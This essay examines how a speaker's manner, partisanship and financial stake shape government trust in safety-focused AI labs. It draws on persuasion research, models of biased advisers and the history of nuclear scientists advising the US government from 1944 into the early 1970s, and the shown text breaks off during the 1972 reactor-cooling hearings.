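# How the messenger's style affects government trust in safety-focused AI labs

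## What officials weigh when a lab warns about its own technology

Frontier AI labs build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People tend to call a lab "safety-focused" when it makes reducing the severe risks of AI part of its stated purpose, tests its models for dangerous abilities and asks governments to regulate the industry. The label has no official definition, and most large labs would say it applies to them to some degree. Commentators use it most often for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

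A government is in an awkward position when a lab that makes its money selling access to a model warns that the model is dangerous. The chief executive might tell a minister that it could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers, and ask for a law requiring every developer to test for this before release. The minister has no quick way to check the claim, since the lab's staff know the model better than anyone in the ministry does and most of the evidence comes from the lab's own tests. The minister therefore judges the claim partly by the person who makes it.

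Officials have some reason to believe a chief executive who warns about the lab's own technology, because companies do not normally run down their own products. But a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Testing rules that a rich company can afford may ruin a small competitor, which raises the worry of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they regulate. A White House adviser accused Anthropic of this in October 2025. The chief executive may also be sincere but wrong, since people who joined a company because they feared AI may see danger too readily. Safety claims include both these warnings and statements that a model is safe enough to use or release. Officials have a simpler reason to doubt the second kind, since the lab profits if they agree.

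A messenger effect is a difference in how an audience receives the same claim depending on who makes it and how. If a minister rejects a chief executive's call for a testing law, there is a messenger effect only if she would have accepted the same proposal from somebody else. If she rejects it because she dislikes regulation, she would have rejected it from anyone, so the chief executive's manner made no difference.

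"Manner" covers several things that can vary separately. A speaker can describe the same test result in a flat or alarmed tone, and can stop at the facts or go on to recommend a policy. Donations, hires, endorsements and even vocabulary can signal a party. Perceived partisanship, an audience's belief that a speaker belongs to or favours a political side, matters whether or not the belief is true. A speaker's financial stake is not strictly a matter of style, but it affects how officials interpret everything else. A speaker can also give advice in a closed meeting or campaign in public. For example, a chief executive with billions at stake can calmly ask for a strict law in private, while a professor who owns no shares denounces the industry on television.

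Psychologists have some evidence on the difference between advising and campaigning. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes experiments in which people found arguments on an issue they cared about less convincing if they knew beforehand that someone meant to persuade them. In 1962, Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger had participants listen to two graduate students talking in the next room. Participants who thought the students did not know anyone was listening moved further towards the students' opinions. A leaked internal memo comes closer to those conditions than a private briefing, where the minister knows she is the target.

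### Source credibility

Source credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a speaker is competent and honest. Officials seldom doubt that an AI lab's engineers understand the model, but they often doubt the lab's motives.

Two Yale psychologists, Hovland and Weiss, ran the classic experiment, published as *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students in a history course four short articles on disputed topics, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine, and each article ended with the name of an author or periodical. Some students read the submarine article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and others read the identical text attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. In an earlier questionnaire, 93.7% of the class had rated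 Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

Across the four topics, a net 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position when students trusted the source, compared with 6.6% when they did not. For the submarine article, the figures were 36.0% when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and zero when it was attributed to *Pravda*. Students learned the facts about equally well either way, scoring 3.36 and 3.26 out of 4 on a quiz, so the source affected whether they accepted the article's position but not how well they understood it. The main analysis covers only 61 students, and the effect reversed on the future of cinemas, where a film-gossip columnist whom few students trusted moved slightly more of them than *Fortune* magazine did.

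Credibility also depended on agreement. Among students who read a trusted source and already shared its view, 71.7% thought the facts justified the author's conclusion, compared with 50.0% of those who had disagreed or had no opinion. Similarly, an official who calls a lab untrustworthy may partly be expressing disagreement with it. Four weeks later, the students had tended to forget which source went with which article, and their initial scepticism about the untrusted material had faded, a pattern now known as the sleeper effect. Officials who deal with the same company every month have less chance to forget which claims came from it.

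A speaker with low credibility can gain some by arguing against self-interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966. According to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly, they found that a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement but persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. A lab that calls its own product dangerous also appears to be arguing against its own interest, and this is the main reason to expect officials to listen.

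The comparison holds only if the audience agrees about where the speaker's interest lies. A criminal clearly benefits from lenient courts, but people dispute whether an AI lab benefits from strict rules. Officials who think the rules would cost the lab money take its warning as an admission against its own interest, while those who think the rules would shut out its rivals take it as a sales pitch.

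Warnings are also easy to make. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because a speaker who did not believe the claim would be unlikely to make the sacrifice involved. Holding back a finished product or turning down a large contract can be a costly signal, while a speech about risk hardly can. Officials still have to estimate how much the lab gave up, which can be hard from outside. A lab that delays a release on safety grounds may lack the computing capacity to serve the customers anyway.

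### Pielke's four roles

Experts argue more about recommending a policy than about any other part of style. Much of that argument uses four roles for experts in policy that the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He illustrated them with a visitor to a town who is looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist publishes research on nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor eats. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers the visitor's factual questions but recommends nothing. An issue advocate tries to get the visitor into one restaurant. An honest broker sets out the range of places to eat and leaves the choice to the visitor.

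Pielke thought the right role for an expert depends on the situation. When people share a goal and the facts are fairly settled, as when a tornado is heading for a building full of people, the pure scientist and the science arbiter serve well enough. When values conflict and the facts are uncertain, he thought experts have to choose between advocacy and brokering. He most sharply criticized what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert claims to be reporting only the science while pressing for a policy.

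Under this scheme, a chief executive who asks for a testing law is an issue advocate, and the same lab's engineers are science arbiters when they answer a ministry's questions about what a model did in a test. One company often does both in the same week. Officials then have to decide whether the lab's advocacy should affect how they read its test results, and a suspicious official will see stealth advocacy in a technical briefing that contains none.

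Pielke distinguished honest brokers, who try to widen or clarify a decision-maker's choices, from advocates, who try to narrow them. One objection is that nobody can be an honest broker, because drawing up the list of options is already a political act. Someone decides whether "stop building such models" appears next to "require tests" and "do nothing". Pielke thought a committee of people with different views was usually better suited to the broker's job than one expert. His account answers the objection fairly well for expert panels, whose members can argue about what belongs on the list. It offers less to the head of a lab, who is an interested party and could hardly present a neutral list that included shutting the lab down.

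The roles of arbiter and advocate are also hard to separate from content. When van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of an article about paved gardens for *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, they found little concrete guidance on how an issue advocate writes. Their advocate's version told readers to remove their garden tiles, admitted scientific uncertainty and mentioned that the author had dug up his own tiles. It was also longer, at 425 words to the arbiter's 331. Comparing an arbiter with an advocate therefore means comparing several changes at once, including the recommendation, which is itself content.

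### Calvert's biased adviser

A lab with a reputation for alarm may still have something to offer an official. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert asked how a rational decision-maker should use advice that is sometimes wrong. He argued that bias can make advice more useful, depending on what the decision-maker would do without it.

In an example with invented numbers, an official thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Adviser A is even-handed and warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Adviser B is an alarmist and warns about 99% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. A would warn about 90 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, and B about 99 dangerous models and 540 safe ones. A warning from A should therefore raise the official's estimate to 50%,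 and one from B to about 15%.

| Adviser | Warnings | Dangerous models among them | Official's belief after a warning | Reassurances | Dangerous models among them | Official's belief after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, even-handed | 180 | 90 | 50% | 820 | 10 | 1.2% |
| B, alarmist | 639 | 99 | 15% | 361 | 1 | 0.3% |

The alarmist's warning barely moves the official, because he warns about most models. His reassurance is rare and therefore strong.

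Which adviser is useful to an official depends on how cautious she is. A permissive official might restrict a model only if she put the chance of danger above 30%, and without advice she would allow it. The even-handed adviser's warning raises her estimate to 50% and changes her decision, but the alarmist can't raise it above 15%. A cautious official might release a model only if she put the chance of danger below 1%, and without advice she would block it. Only the alarmist can change her decision, because his reassurance lowers her estimate to 0.3%, while the even-handed adviser's lowers it only to 1.2%.

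Calvert concluded that under some reasonable conditions a rational decision-maker should favour sources that already lean the same way, a practice called selective exposure. In the example, this is how the cautious official learns something she could act on, though from outside it looks like closed-mindedness. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal would do in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. If a lab that warns about almost everything tells a government that a particular fear is overblown, the government has some reason to take notice.

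The result rests on assumptions that fit AI labs badly. It assumes the official knows how often each adviser warns about dangerous models and about safe ones, but no government has a long record of dangerous models from which to work that out. Two officials with the same 10% starting belief can hear the same warning and end up at 50% if they take the speaker for an A, or at 15% if they take the speaker for a B. Without a track record to go on, an official may treat an alarmed voice or a partisan connection as evidence about which kind of adviser is speaking. Doing so isn't necessarily irrational, though the evidence may not be good.

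The adviser in the model also reports by fixed habit and has no stake in the answer, while a lab has a large one. Suppose commercial pressure leads the alarmist to keep quiet about half of the dangerous models, perhaps the ones that would be most expensive to hold back. He now reassures the official about 50 dangerous models and 360 safe ones. The chance of danger is about 12% after a reassurance, slightly higher than before he spoke, and about 8% after a warning. His advice has become worthless, and the official would have to know about the pressure to realize this.

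Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's model and gave the adviser preferences of his own. A policy-maker decides whether to go ahead with a project, which here could be allowing an AI model on to the market. Her gain is *p* + *θ*, where *p* is her leaning towards the project and *θ* is its unknown quality, somewhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser can see *θ*. His gain is *a* + *θ*, and he recommends the project whenever that is positive.

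Suppose *t* is 10 and *p* is 2. An adviser who shares the official's leaning (*a* = 2) advises against the project only when *θ* is below −2. The average quality in those cases is −6, so the official expects to lose 4 by going ahead, and she stops. An adviser who is strongly opposed (*a* = −7) advises against it whenever *θ* is below 7, which is 85% of the time. The average quality in those cases is only −1.5, so the official still expects to gain 0.5, and she goes ahead whatever he says. In general, she ignores any adviser whose *a* is below 2*p* − *t*, which is −6 here. A permissive government would likewise ignore a lab it believes would object to nearly any release, even when the lab's objection is sound.

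A minister who needs only information does best with an adviser who has exactly her own leaning. Letterie and Swank show that if parliament must approve a project and its median member leans strongly enough against the project, she does better with an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's, because his recommendation also has to convince parliament. A minister might therefore believe a lab's warning in private and still keep the lab at a distance, because the legislators whose votes she needs do not trust it.

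*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to investigate but discloses less of what they find. Che and Kartik find that some disagreement is still better than none. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader chooses between a well-informed adviser with a bias and a less informed one who is politically aligned. As the bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful, but if it grows further, the leader drops the informed adviser instead. Officials could likewise stop consulting a lab they see as too biased, even if it knows more about its models than anyone else.

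### Experiments and historical cases

Experiments are the cleanest way to find a messenger effect. Hovland and Weiss changed only the name under an article, so the name must explain the difference in readers' responses. But their readers were Yale students, and most later experiments have also used students or members of the public. Officials differ from these groups in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. They meet the same speakers repeatedly, have staff who can check some of what the speakers say, and can ask for private briefings. They also belong to a party or serve one, and may have to defend their decisions before a committee. Their trust could depend more on a speaker's record, or more on politics, than the public's does.

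Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* that experiments on political leaders always test them alone, although leaders make many of their most important decisions in small groups. They collected the records of 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and used the biographies of 1,134 participants to estimate how inclined each was to favour the use of force. Presidents chose conflict more often when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. So advisers do influence officials at the highest level, but the study doesn't show a messenger effect, because hawkish advisers also said different things from dovish ones. Advisers can also lose access. Jost and colleagues cite Lyndon Johnson, who shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey,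 out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

Historical cases involve real officials, but too much changes at once to isolate the effect of style. When a government turns against an expert, the expert has often become more outspoken in the same months that a new administration took office and the policy at stake became more expensive. The most useful cases are those in which officials heard much the same claim from two different speakers, or in which one speaker changed manner but kept to the same claim. If officials were content with a speaker's tone until the two sides quarrelled over policy, the tone is unlikely to have caused the quarrel. Officials' own explanations need some caution, because "too political" and "alarmist" are convenient labels for an adviser whose advice would be expensive to follow.

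## Nuclear scientists and the US government, 1944 to 1974

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs began warning governments about them before the first one exploded. Over the next thirty years, a fairly small group of scientists advised officials in private or campaigned in public, and several did both, so officials often heard much the same message from very different people. Most accounts of these encounters come from the scientists themselves or from people who study scientists. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that historians of science are biased towards putting scientists at the centre of their stories. That bias can make one bad meeting with a president look more important than it was.

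### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who pioneered the quantum theory of the atom, escaped from occupied Denmark in September 1943 and learned in London how far the Allies had got in building an atomic bomb. He came to think that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. He thought secrecy would destroy what trust the three countries had in each other and start an arms race, while an early approach might lead to international control of atomic weapons.

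Bohr spread the idea quietly, through people he trusted. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and an old friend of President Roosevelt, described it to the president early in 1944 and came away sure that Roosevelt was impressed. Bohr took this news to London, where his friends arranged for him to meet Winston Churchill on 16 May. One of them, Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, dreaded the meeting. He wrote to Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might keep a preoccupied prime minister from understanding him. Dale was right, according to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), written by the director of the Niels Bohr Archive. Churchill, three weeks away from the Normandy landings, talked to Cherwell about other matters and hardly let Bohr explain himself.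 *Politics or physics?* (DeGroot, 2013) reports that he asked Cherwell, "What is he talking about, politics or physics?"

The question suggests that the whisper was only part of the problem. Churchill did not think a physicist should advise him on foreign policy. According to Steven Shapin in the London Review of Books, Churchill wrote in 1937 that scientists should have no more influence on government policy than dentists. Cherwell was the exception. He was a rich, well-connected Tory who could summarize a scientific question in half a page, and he had once explained the new physics to Churchill's dinner guests in five minutes. Style and politics helped a scientist get Churchill to listen, although DeGroot adds that Churchill was reluctant to take political advice even from a scientist unless it matched his own opinion.

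Six days after the meeting, Bohr wrote to Churchill more humbly. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he reported on the American laboratories, said that responsibility for the bomb rested "with the statesmen alone", and described scientists as people who could only supply technical information. In Pielke's terms, he had moved from issue advocate to science arbiter, though he still mentioned the problem of control. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory where Bohr had been working, told the story in lectures that The New York Review of Books later printed, and he knew of no reply.

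Roosevelt received Bohr on 26 August 1944 and seemed to agree with him. Bohr left believing he had changed American policy. Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home, and decided the opposite. In the Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), Churchill's copy of the text, they rejected the suggestion that "the world should be informed" about the project and called for enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

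Bohr's vagueness may have done some harm here. Oppenheimer pointed out that the two leaders had turned down something Bohr never proposed. Bohr wanted a private approach to Stalin, with no public announcement until the two sides had reached an understanding. But the suspicion had other causes. The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Russia, and the British secret service had helped Bohr write his refusal. Bohr had also discussed the bomb with Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance to know about it. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, discussed the matter that September and saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters, according to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944).

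A clearer speaker than Bohr would probably have got no further. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, argued that Roosevelt had decided to exclude the Soviet Union well before he met Bohr. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in August 1943 not to share information about the bomb with anyone else without each other's consent, and in June 1944 they agreed to seek joint control of the uranium supply. After talking to Bohr and Frankfurter, Roosevelt took no steps towards their plan and never discussed it with interest with any associate. Bernstein called this "genial deception", Roosevelt's habit of sending visitors away happy.

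Bush and his deputy, James Conant, are the best comparison with Bohr. They were trusted administrators without Bohr's difficulty expressing himself, and by September 1944 they too wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it. Roosevelt had overridden their objections to an exclusive partnership with Britain in 1943, and in 1944 he settled post-war atomic policy with Churchill without consulting them. Some historians, including James MacGregor Burns, think Roosevelt had been sincere with Bohr and suddenly reversed himself in the Hyde Park agreement. There is a little evidence that Bohr influenced him. Days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb or only threaten to use it, and Bush thought the question came from Bohr. Even if these historians are right, Churchill changed Roosevelt's mind after Bohr had already made a good impression.

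### Szilard outside and the scientific panel inside

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who later worked at the project's Chicago laboratory, drafted a warning about German atomic research. He had Albert Einstein sign it because Roosevelt knew of Einstein but not of Szilard, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*. Roosevelt responded by setting up an advisory committee on uranium. Szilard's own manner helped him less. On a wartime security form he gave his hobby as "baiting the brass", according to a profile published by AIP. Groves distrusted him so much that he tried to have him interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, refused.

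Szilard's views also changed. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up work on the bomb, reasoning that the public would not make the sacrifices needed for peace unless it had seen what atomic weapons could do. By March 1945 he was arguing that America's vulnerability to atomic attack made international control essential. Einstein again wrote him an introduction to Roosevelt at his request, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could meet him. A White House aide then sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be Truman's secretary of state, and Szilard and two colleagues met Byrnes in South Carolina on 28 May.

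The meeting went badly. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage, which astonished his visitors. Byrnes wrote in his memoirs that Szilard's demeanour and wish to take part in policymaking had put him off. This is unusually direct evidence for an effect of manner, since an official recorded that he disliked the messenger and why. However, Byrnes was writing more than a decade later, and three days after the meeting he heard a similar proposal from people he had no such reason to dislike.

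On 31 May Bush and Conant argued to the Interim Committee, which Stimson had formed to advise on atomic policy, for informing the Soviets before using the bomb, as a first step towards international control. Groves replied that the Soviets lacked uranium and would need about twenty years to build a bomb. Byrnes feared that if Stalin heard even general information, he would ask to become a partner, and the committee voted for secrecy. Byrnes therefore rejected the plan from Bush and Conant, who were insiders, as firmly as he had rejected Szilard's version.

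The insiders, unlike Szilard, had a second chance to persuade Byrnes. On 21 June the committee, Byrnes included, reversed itself and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon and mention future talks. Bernstein credits the persistence of Bush and Conant, with support from the committee's scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. But the new advice had very little effect on what Truman did. At the Potsdam conference in July, he merely remarked to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and said nothing about controlling it.

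The scientific panel also considered the other proposal from Chicago. Early in June 1945 a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck, with Szilard among its members, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city and to seek international control. Stimson's assistant passed the Franck Report to the panel, which answered on 16 June that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The panel endorsed direct military use, then said that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Pielke would probably have called this stealth advocacy, although the panel had only answered the question Stimson's office put to it.

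Officials had reason to prefer the panel's answer because it matched what they already planned to do. Bernstein found that Roosevelt, Truman and their advisers had nearly always assumed they would use the bomb once they had it. The panel's members did not know that the invasion of Japan was not due until November, and a month before the first test they were unsure how impressive the explosion would be. Oppenheimer guessed only 300 tons of TNT in the betting pool on the test's power.

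Opponents with higher standing than Franck were also unsuccessful. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, suggested at a White House meeting on 18 June that the United States should warn the Japanese emperor about the bomb. The others objected that the bomb might not work. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, made a written case for a warning nine days later, also without effect.

Szilard went ahead with a petition to Truman in July, and 155 project scientists signed it, according to The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians*. Groves kept it from reaching the president before the bombing of Hiroshima. An admired colleague might have got the petition to Truman, but given what happened to McCloy and Bard, it is hard to believe the result would have been different.

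Szilard's style suited Congress better. After the war he and other project scientists lobbied openly against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy. In 1946 Congress passed a rival bill that created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

### Oppenheimer and Truman

Oppenheimer had got on well with officials during the war, and on 25 October 1945 he met Truman at the White House to talk about international control. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the conflicting versions of the meeting. Everyone agrees that Oppenheimer said something that annoyed Truman, but nobody recorded the conversation. The earliest account is a memo that Truman wrote in 1946, which the history site Bunk prints. In it Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said there was blood on them. In some later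 versions Truman answers that the blood is on his own hands, or offers a handkerchief.

Truman wrote the memo about half a year after the meeting, when he was forwarding a letter in which Oppenheimer questioned the wisdom of the navy's coming atomic tests. That policy disagreement had just reminded Truman of the meeting and may have made him remember it more harshly. This complicates the common account, in which Oppenheimer lost Truman's trust by showing too much emotion.

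The visit also did little harm to Oppenheimer's influence. In November 1945 Truman joined the British and Canadian prime ministers in calling for international control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Oppenheimer sat on the panel that drew up the first American plan for it. When the AEC began work in 1947, Truman appointed him to its General Advisory Committee, whose members made him chairman. He held that post for more than five years, although Truman had no wish to see him in the Oval Office again. Officials who valued his knowledge kept consulting him whether or not Truman liked him.

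### The hydrogen bomb and the 1954 hearing

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The AEC then had to decide whether to rush development of a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which it expected could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October without one of its nine members, Glenn Seaborg, who was abroad. The other eight thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and they unanimously advised against making it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", though they tied American restraint to a pledge by other nations.

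The members gave this advice about as properly as they could, in a secret report to the body that had asked for it. They kept their technical estimate separate from their moral objection. A majority of the commissioners agreed with them.

Edward Teller, by contrast, spent the autumn of 1949 pressing scientists and politicians to back a hydrogen bomb. He was a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942. Lawrence joined him, as did Lewis Strauss, a financier who sat on the commission, and Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

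Truman would very probably have made the same decision on the hydrogen bomb if Teller had not campaigned for it. The military chiefs wanted the weapon, McMahon was pressing for it, and Truman had just learned that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been spying for the Soviets at Los Alamos. At the final meeting, which lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers agreed that they could, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. The case for restraint did not come only from scientists who could be dismissed as emotional. George Kennan, the government's leading expert on the Soviet Union, had also argued for it in a long paper that month.

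Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller helped found, studied the declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The committee had argued that the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first.

In November 1953 William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and the AEC, which Strauss now chaired, charged him with past Communist associations and with having opposed the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in April 1954 the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, made him concede that the majority of advisers in 1949 had opposed the whole programme, not merely a crash effort. According to Time's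 *The Oppenheimer Case*, he also had difficulty answering whether the advisers had been unanimous. Seaborg had written to him before the 1949 meeting, reluctantly leaning towards the bomb.

A three-man board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the decision four to one. They no longer cited his advice on the bomb and relied instead on his associations and what they called defects of character, chiefly the lies he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviets.

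Oppenheimer's politics cannot explain why he lost his clearance when he did. The AEC had most of the same information in 1947, including about his Communist friends and relatives, and cleared him that year with Strauss's vote. His advice does not fully explain the loss either, because Fermi, Rabi and Conant had signed equally strong statements and kept their clearances. Rabi succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee.

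Oppenheimer could be charming, but one interviewee told the Nuclear Museum that he could also be brittle and cruel, and would call a graduate student stupid in front of the class. In 1949 he publicly ridiculed Strauss's objections to exporting radioactive isotopes for research, and Strauss did not forget it. Teller testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal but found his conduct confusing, and would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better.

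The most likely explanation combines these causes. Oppenheimer's advice made powerful people want him out, and his past gave them grounds for a case they could not have brought against Fermi. His manner mattered mainly because it had made an enemy of Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Historians still disagree about how much his past mattered. Gregg Herken has argued that Oppenheimer belonged to a secret Communist unit before the war. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin doubt that he was ever a party member and see the hearing as punishment for dissent. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the process had been unfair.

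### The President's Science Advisory Committee

Eisenhower meanwhile relied on other scientists, many of whom shared Oppenheimer's doubts. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, he moved an existing advisory group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became his science adviser, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky succeeded him in 1959. In their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote that the committee's main job was to give independent technical advice that could counterbalance the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies.

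In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that further testing would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout, and he became more hesitant about a test ban. He had no scientists of his own to check the claim. Early in 1958 Killian asked a panel under Hans Bethe, the former chief theorist at Los Alamos, to study whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. The panel thought a network of monitoring stations could detect most of them. Experts from East and West met in Geneva that summer and agreed on the outline of such a network. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing, and a moratorium began in the autumn.

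Teller still opposed a test ban, and he and his allies argued that the Soviets could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. In January 1959 the committee reported that new seismic data made underground tests harder to identify than the Geneva experts had supposed, although this weakened the case for a ban, which most of its members favoured. With Kistiakowsky as science adviser, the administration responded by proposing a narrower treaty that would ban underground tests only if they were large enough to detect. A summit in Paris that might have advanced the treaty collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Eisenhower left office without an agreement.

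Eisenhower later told Killian that the scientists on his advisory committee were one of the few groups in Washington who seemed to be there to help the country rather than themselves. He was judging their motives, the part of source credibility that officials usually doubt. In his farewell address he warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite", and he told York afterwards that he had been thinking of Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Eisenhower had heard both sides at length, and he trusted the committee's quiet advice over Teller's and von Braun's salesmanship.

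Eisenhower also agreed with the committee, which weakens the inference. He wanted a test ban and counted his failure to get one among his greatest disappointments. Calvert's model predicts that he would seek out advisers who leaned his way. The committee was also not a pure honest broker, since its members recommended policies as well as setting out choices. They differed from Teller mostly in that they argued in private, reported awkward findings and had no laboratory whose budget depended on the answer.

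The committee could also take up an outsider's warning. In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson attacked the overuse of pesticides in *Silent Spring*, and the chemical industry's defenders dismissed her as hysterical. President Kennedy asked the committee to investigate, and its 1963 report reached much the same conclusion about long-lasting pesticides such as DDT. Primack and von Hippel, in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, present the report as the advisory system at its best. Officials could accept the conclusion more easily from the committee than from Carson, although Kennedy would probably not have requested the report without her book.

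The arrangement depended on members keeping their disagreements private, but by the late 1960s some had stopped doing so. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had served on the committee, published a critique of missile defence in *Scientific American*, based on physics they had worked through for the committee's panels. In 1969 Nixon asked Congress to fund a missile defence system called Safeguard. Several former science advisers testified against it, and the Senate came within a vote of stopping it.

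When advisers kept their advice confidential, officials could misrepresent it. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, cited an expert committee's report as showing that the Safeguard equipment would do the job. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the committee, objected that it had not made the recommendations Foster attributed to it (Primack and von Hippel, *Invoking the Experts*).

The supersonic airliner shows the difference between private advice and public argument most clearly. Garwin led a panel that reported to Nixon in March 1969 and advised against funding the aircraft. The administration kept the report secret and went on asking Congress for money. In 1970 Garwin, now a member of the committee again, testified against the airliner as a private citizen without disclosing the report. Congress cut off the funds in March 1971. His testimony helped to end the project, though the same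 opinion given privately had not changed the administration's policy.

Nixon abolished the committee and its supporting office early in 1973. Guyford Stever, who inherited some of their duties as director of the National Science Foundation, wrote in *In War and Peace* (2002) that members' public opposition to missile defence and the airliner was certainly "an immediate reason". There may have been others. Nearly two years had passed since the airliner vote, Nixon was cutting back the White House staff after his re-election, and relations between the committee and the presidency had already cooled under Lyndon Johnson, partly over the Vietnam War. If the committee had opposed Safeguard only in private, it might still have lost its influence, as Garwin's shelved report suggests, but Nixon would have had less reason to abolish it.

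In August 1974, the counsel to the new president, Gerald Ford, received a letter (now in the Ford Library) reporting that most people who had studied the new arrangements thought them insufficient. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

### The reactor-cooling hearings

Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall never had access to a president. Ford was a young economics researcher at Harvard. In 1971 he noticed that the AEC was about to license a nuclear power plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts, and that almost nobody knew the public could ask for a hearing. The *Boston Globe* at first ran a short article that left out the deadline for requesting one. As Primack and von Hippel describe in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, Ford had to make several phone calls to get his own letter into the paper days before the deadline. Meanwhile a reporter had put him in touch with the Union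 of Concerned Scientists, a group that had begun at MIT in 1969. Kendall, an MIT physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize, was one of its founders.

They settled on one technical question, whether the emergency system would flood the core quickly enough to stop the fuel from melting if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the emergency water had failed to reach the core. The AEC issued interim safety rules in 1971 and opened a public hearing on them in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the commission's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utility companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, for which the Union of Concerned Scientists did the technical work. AEC employees sat as the hearing board.

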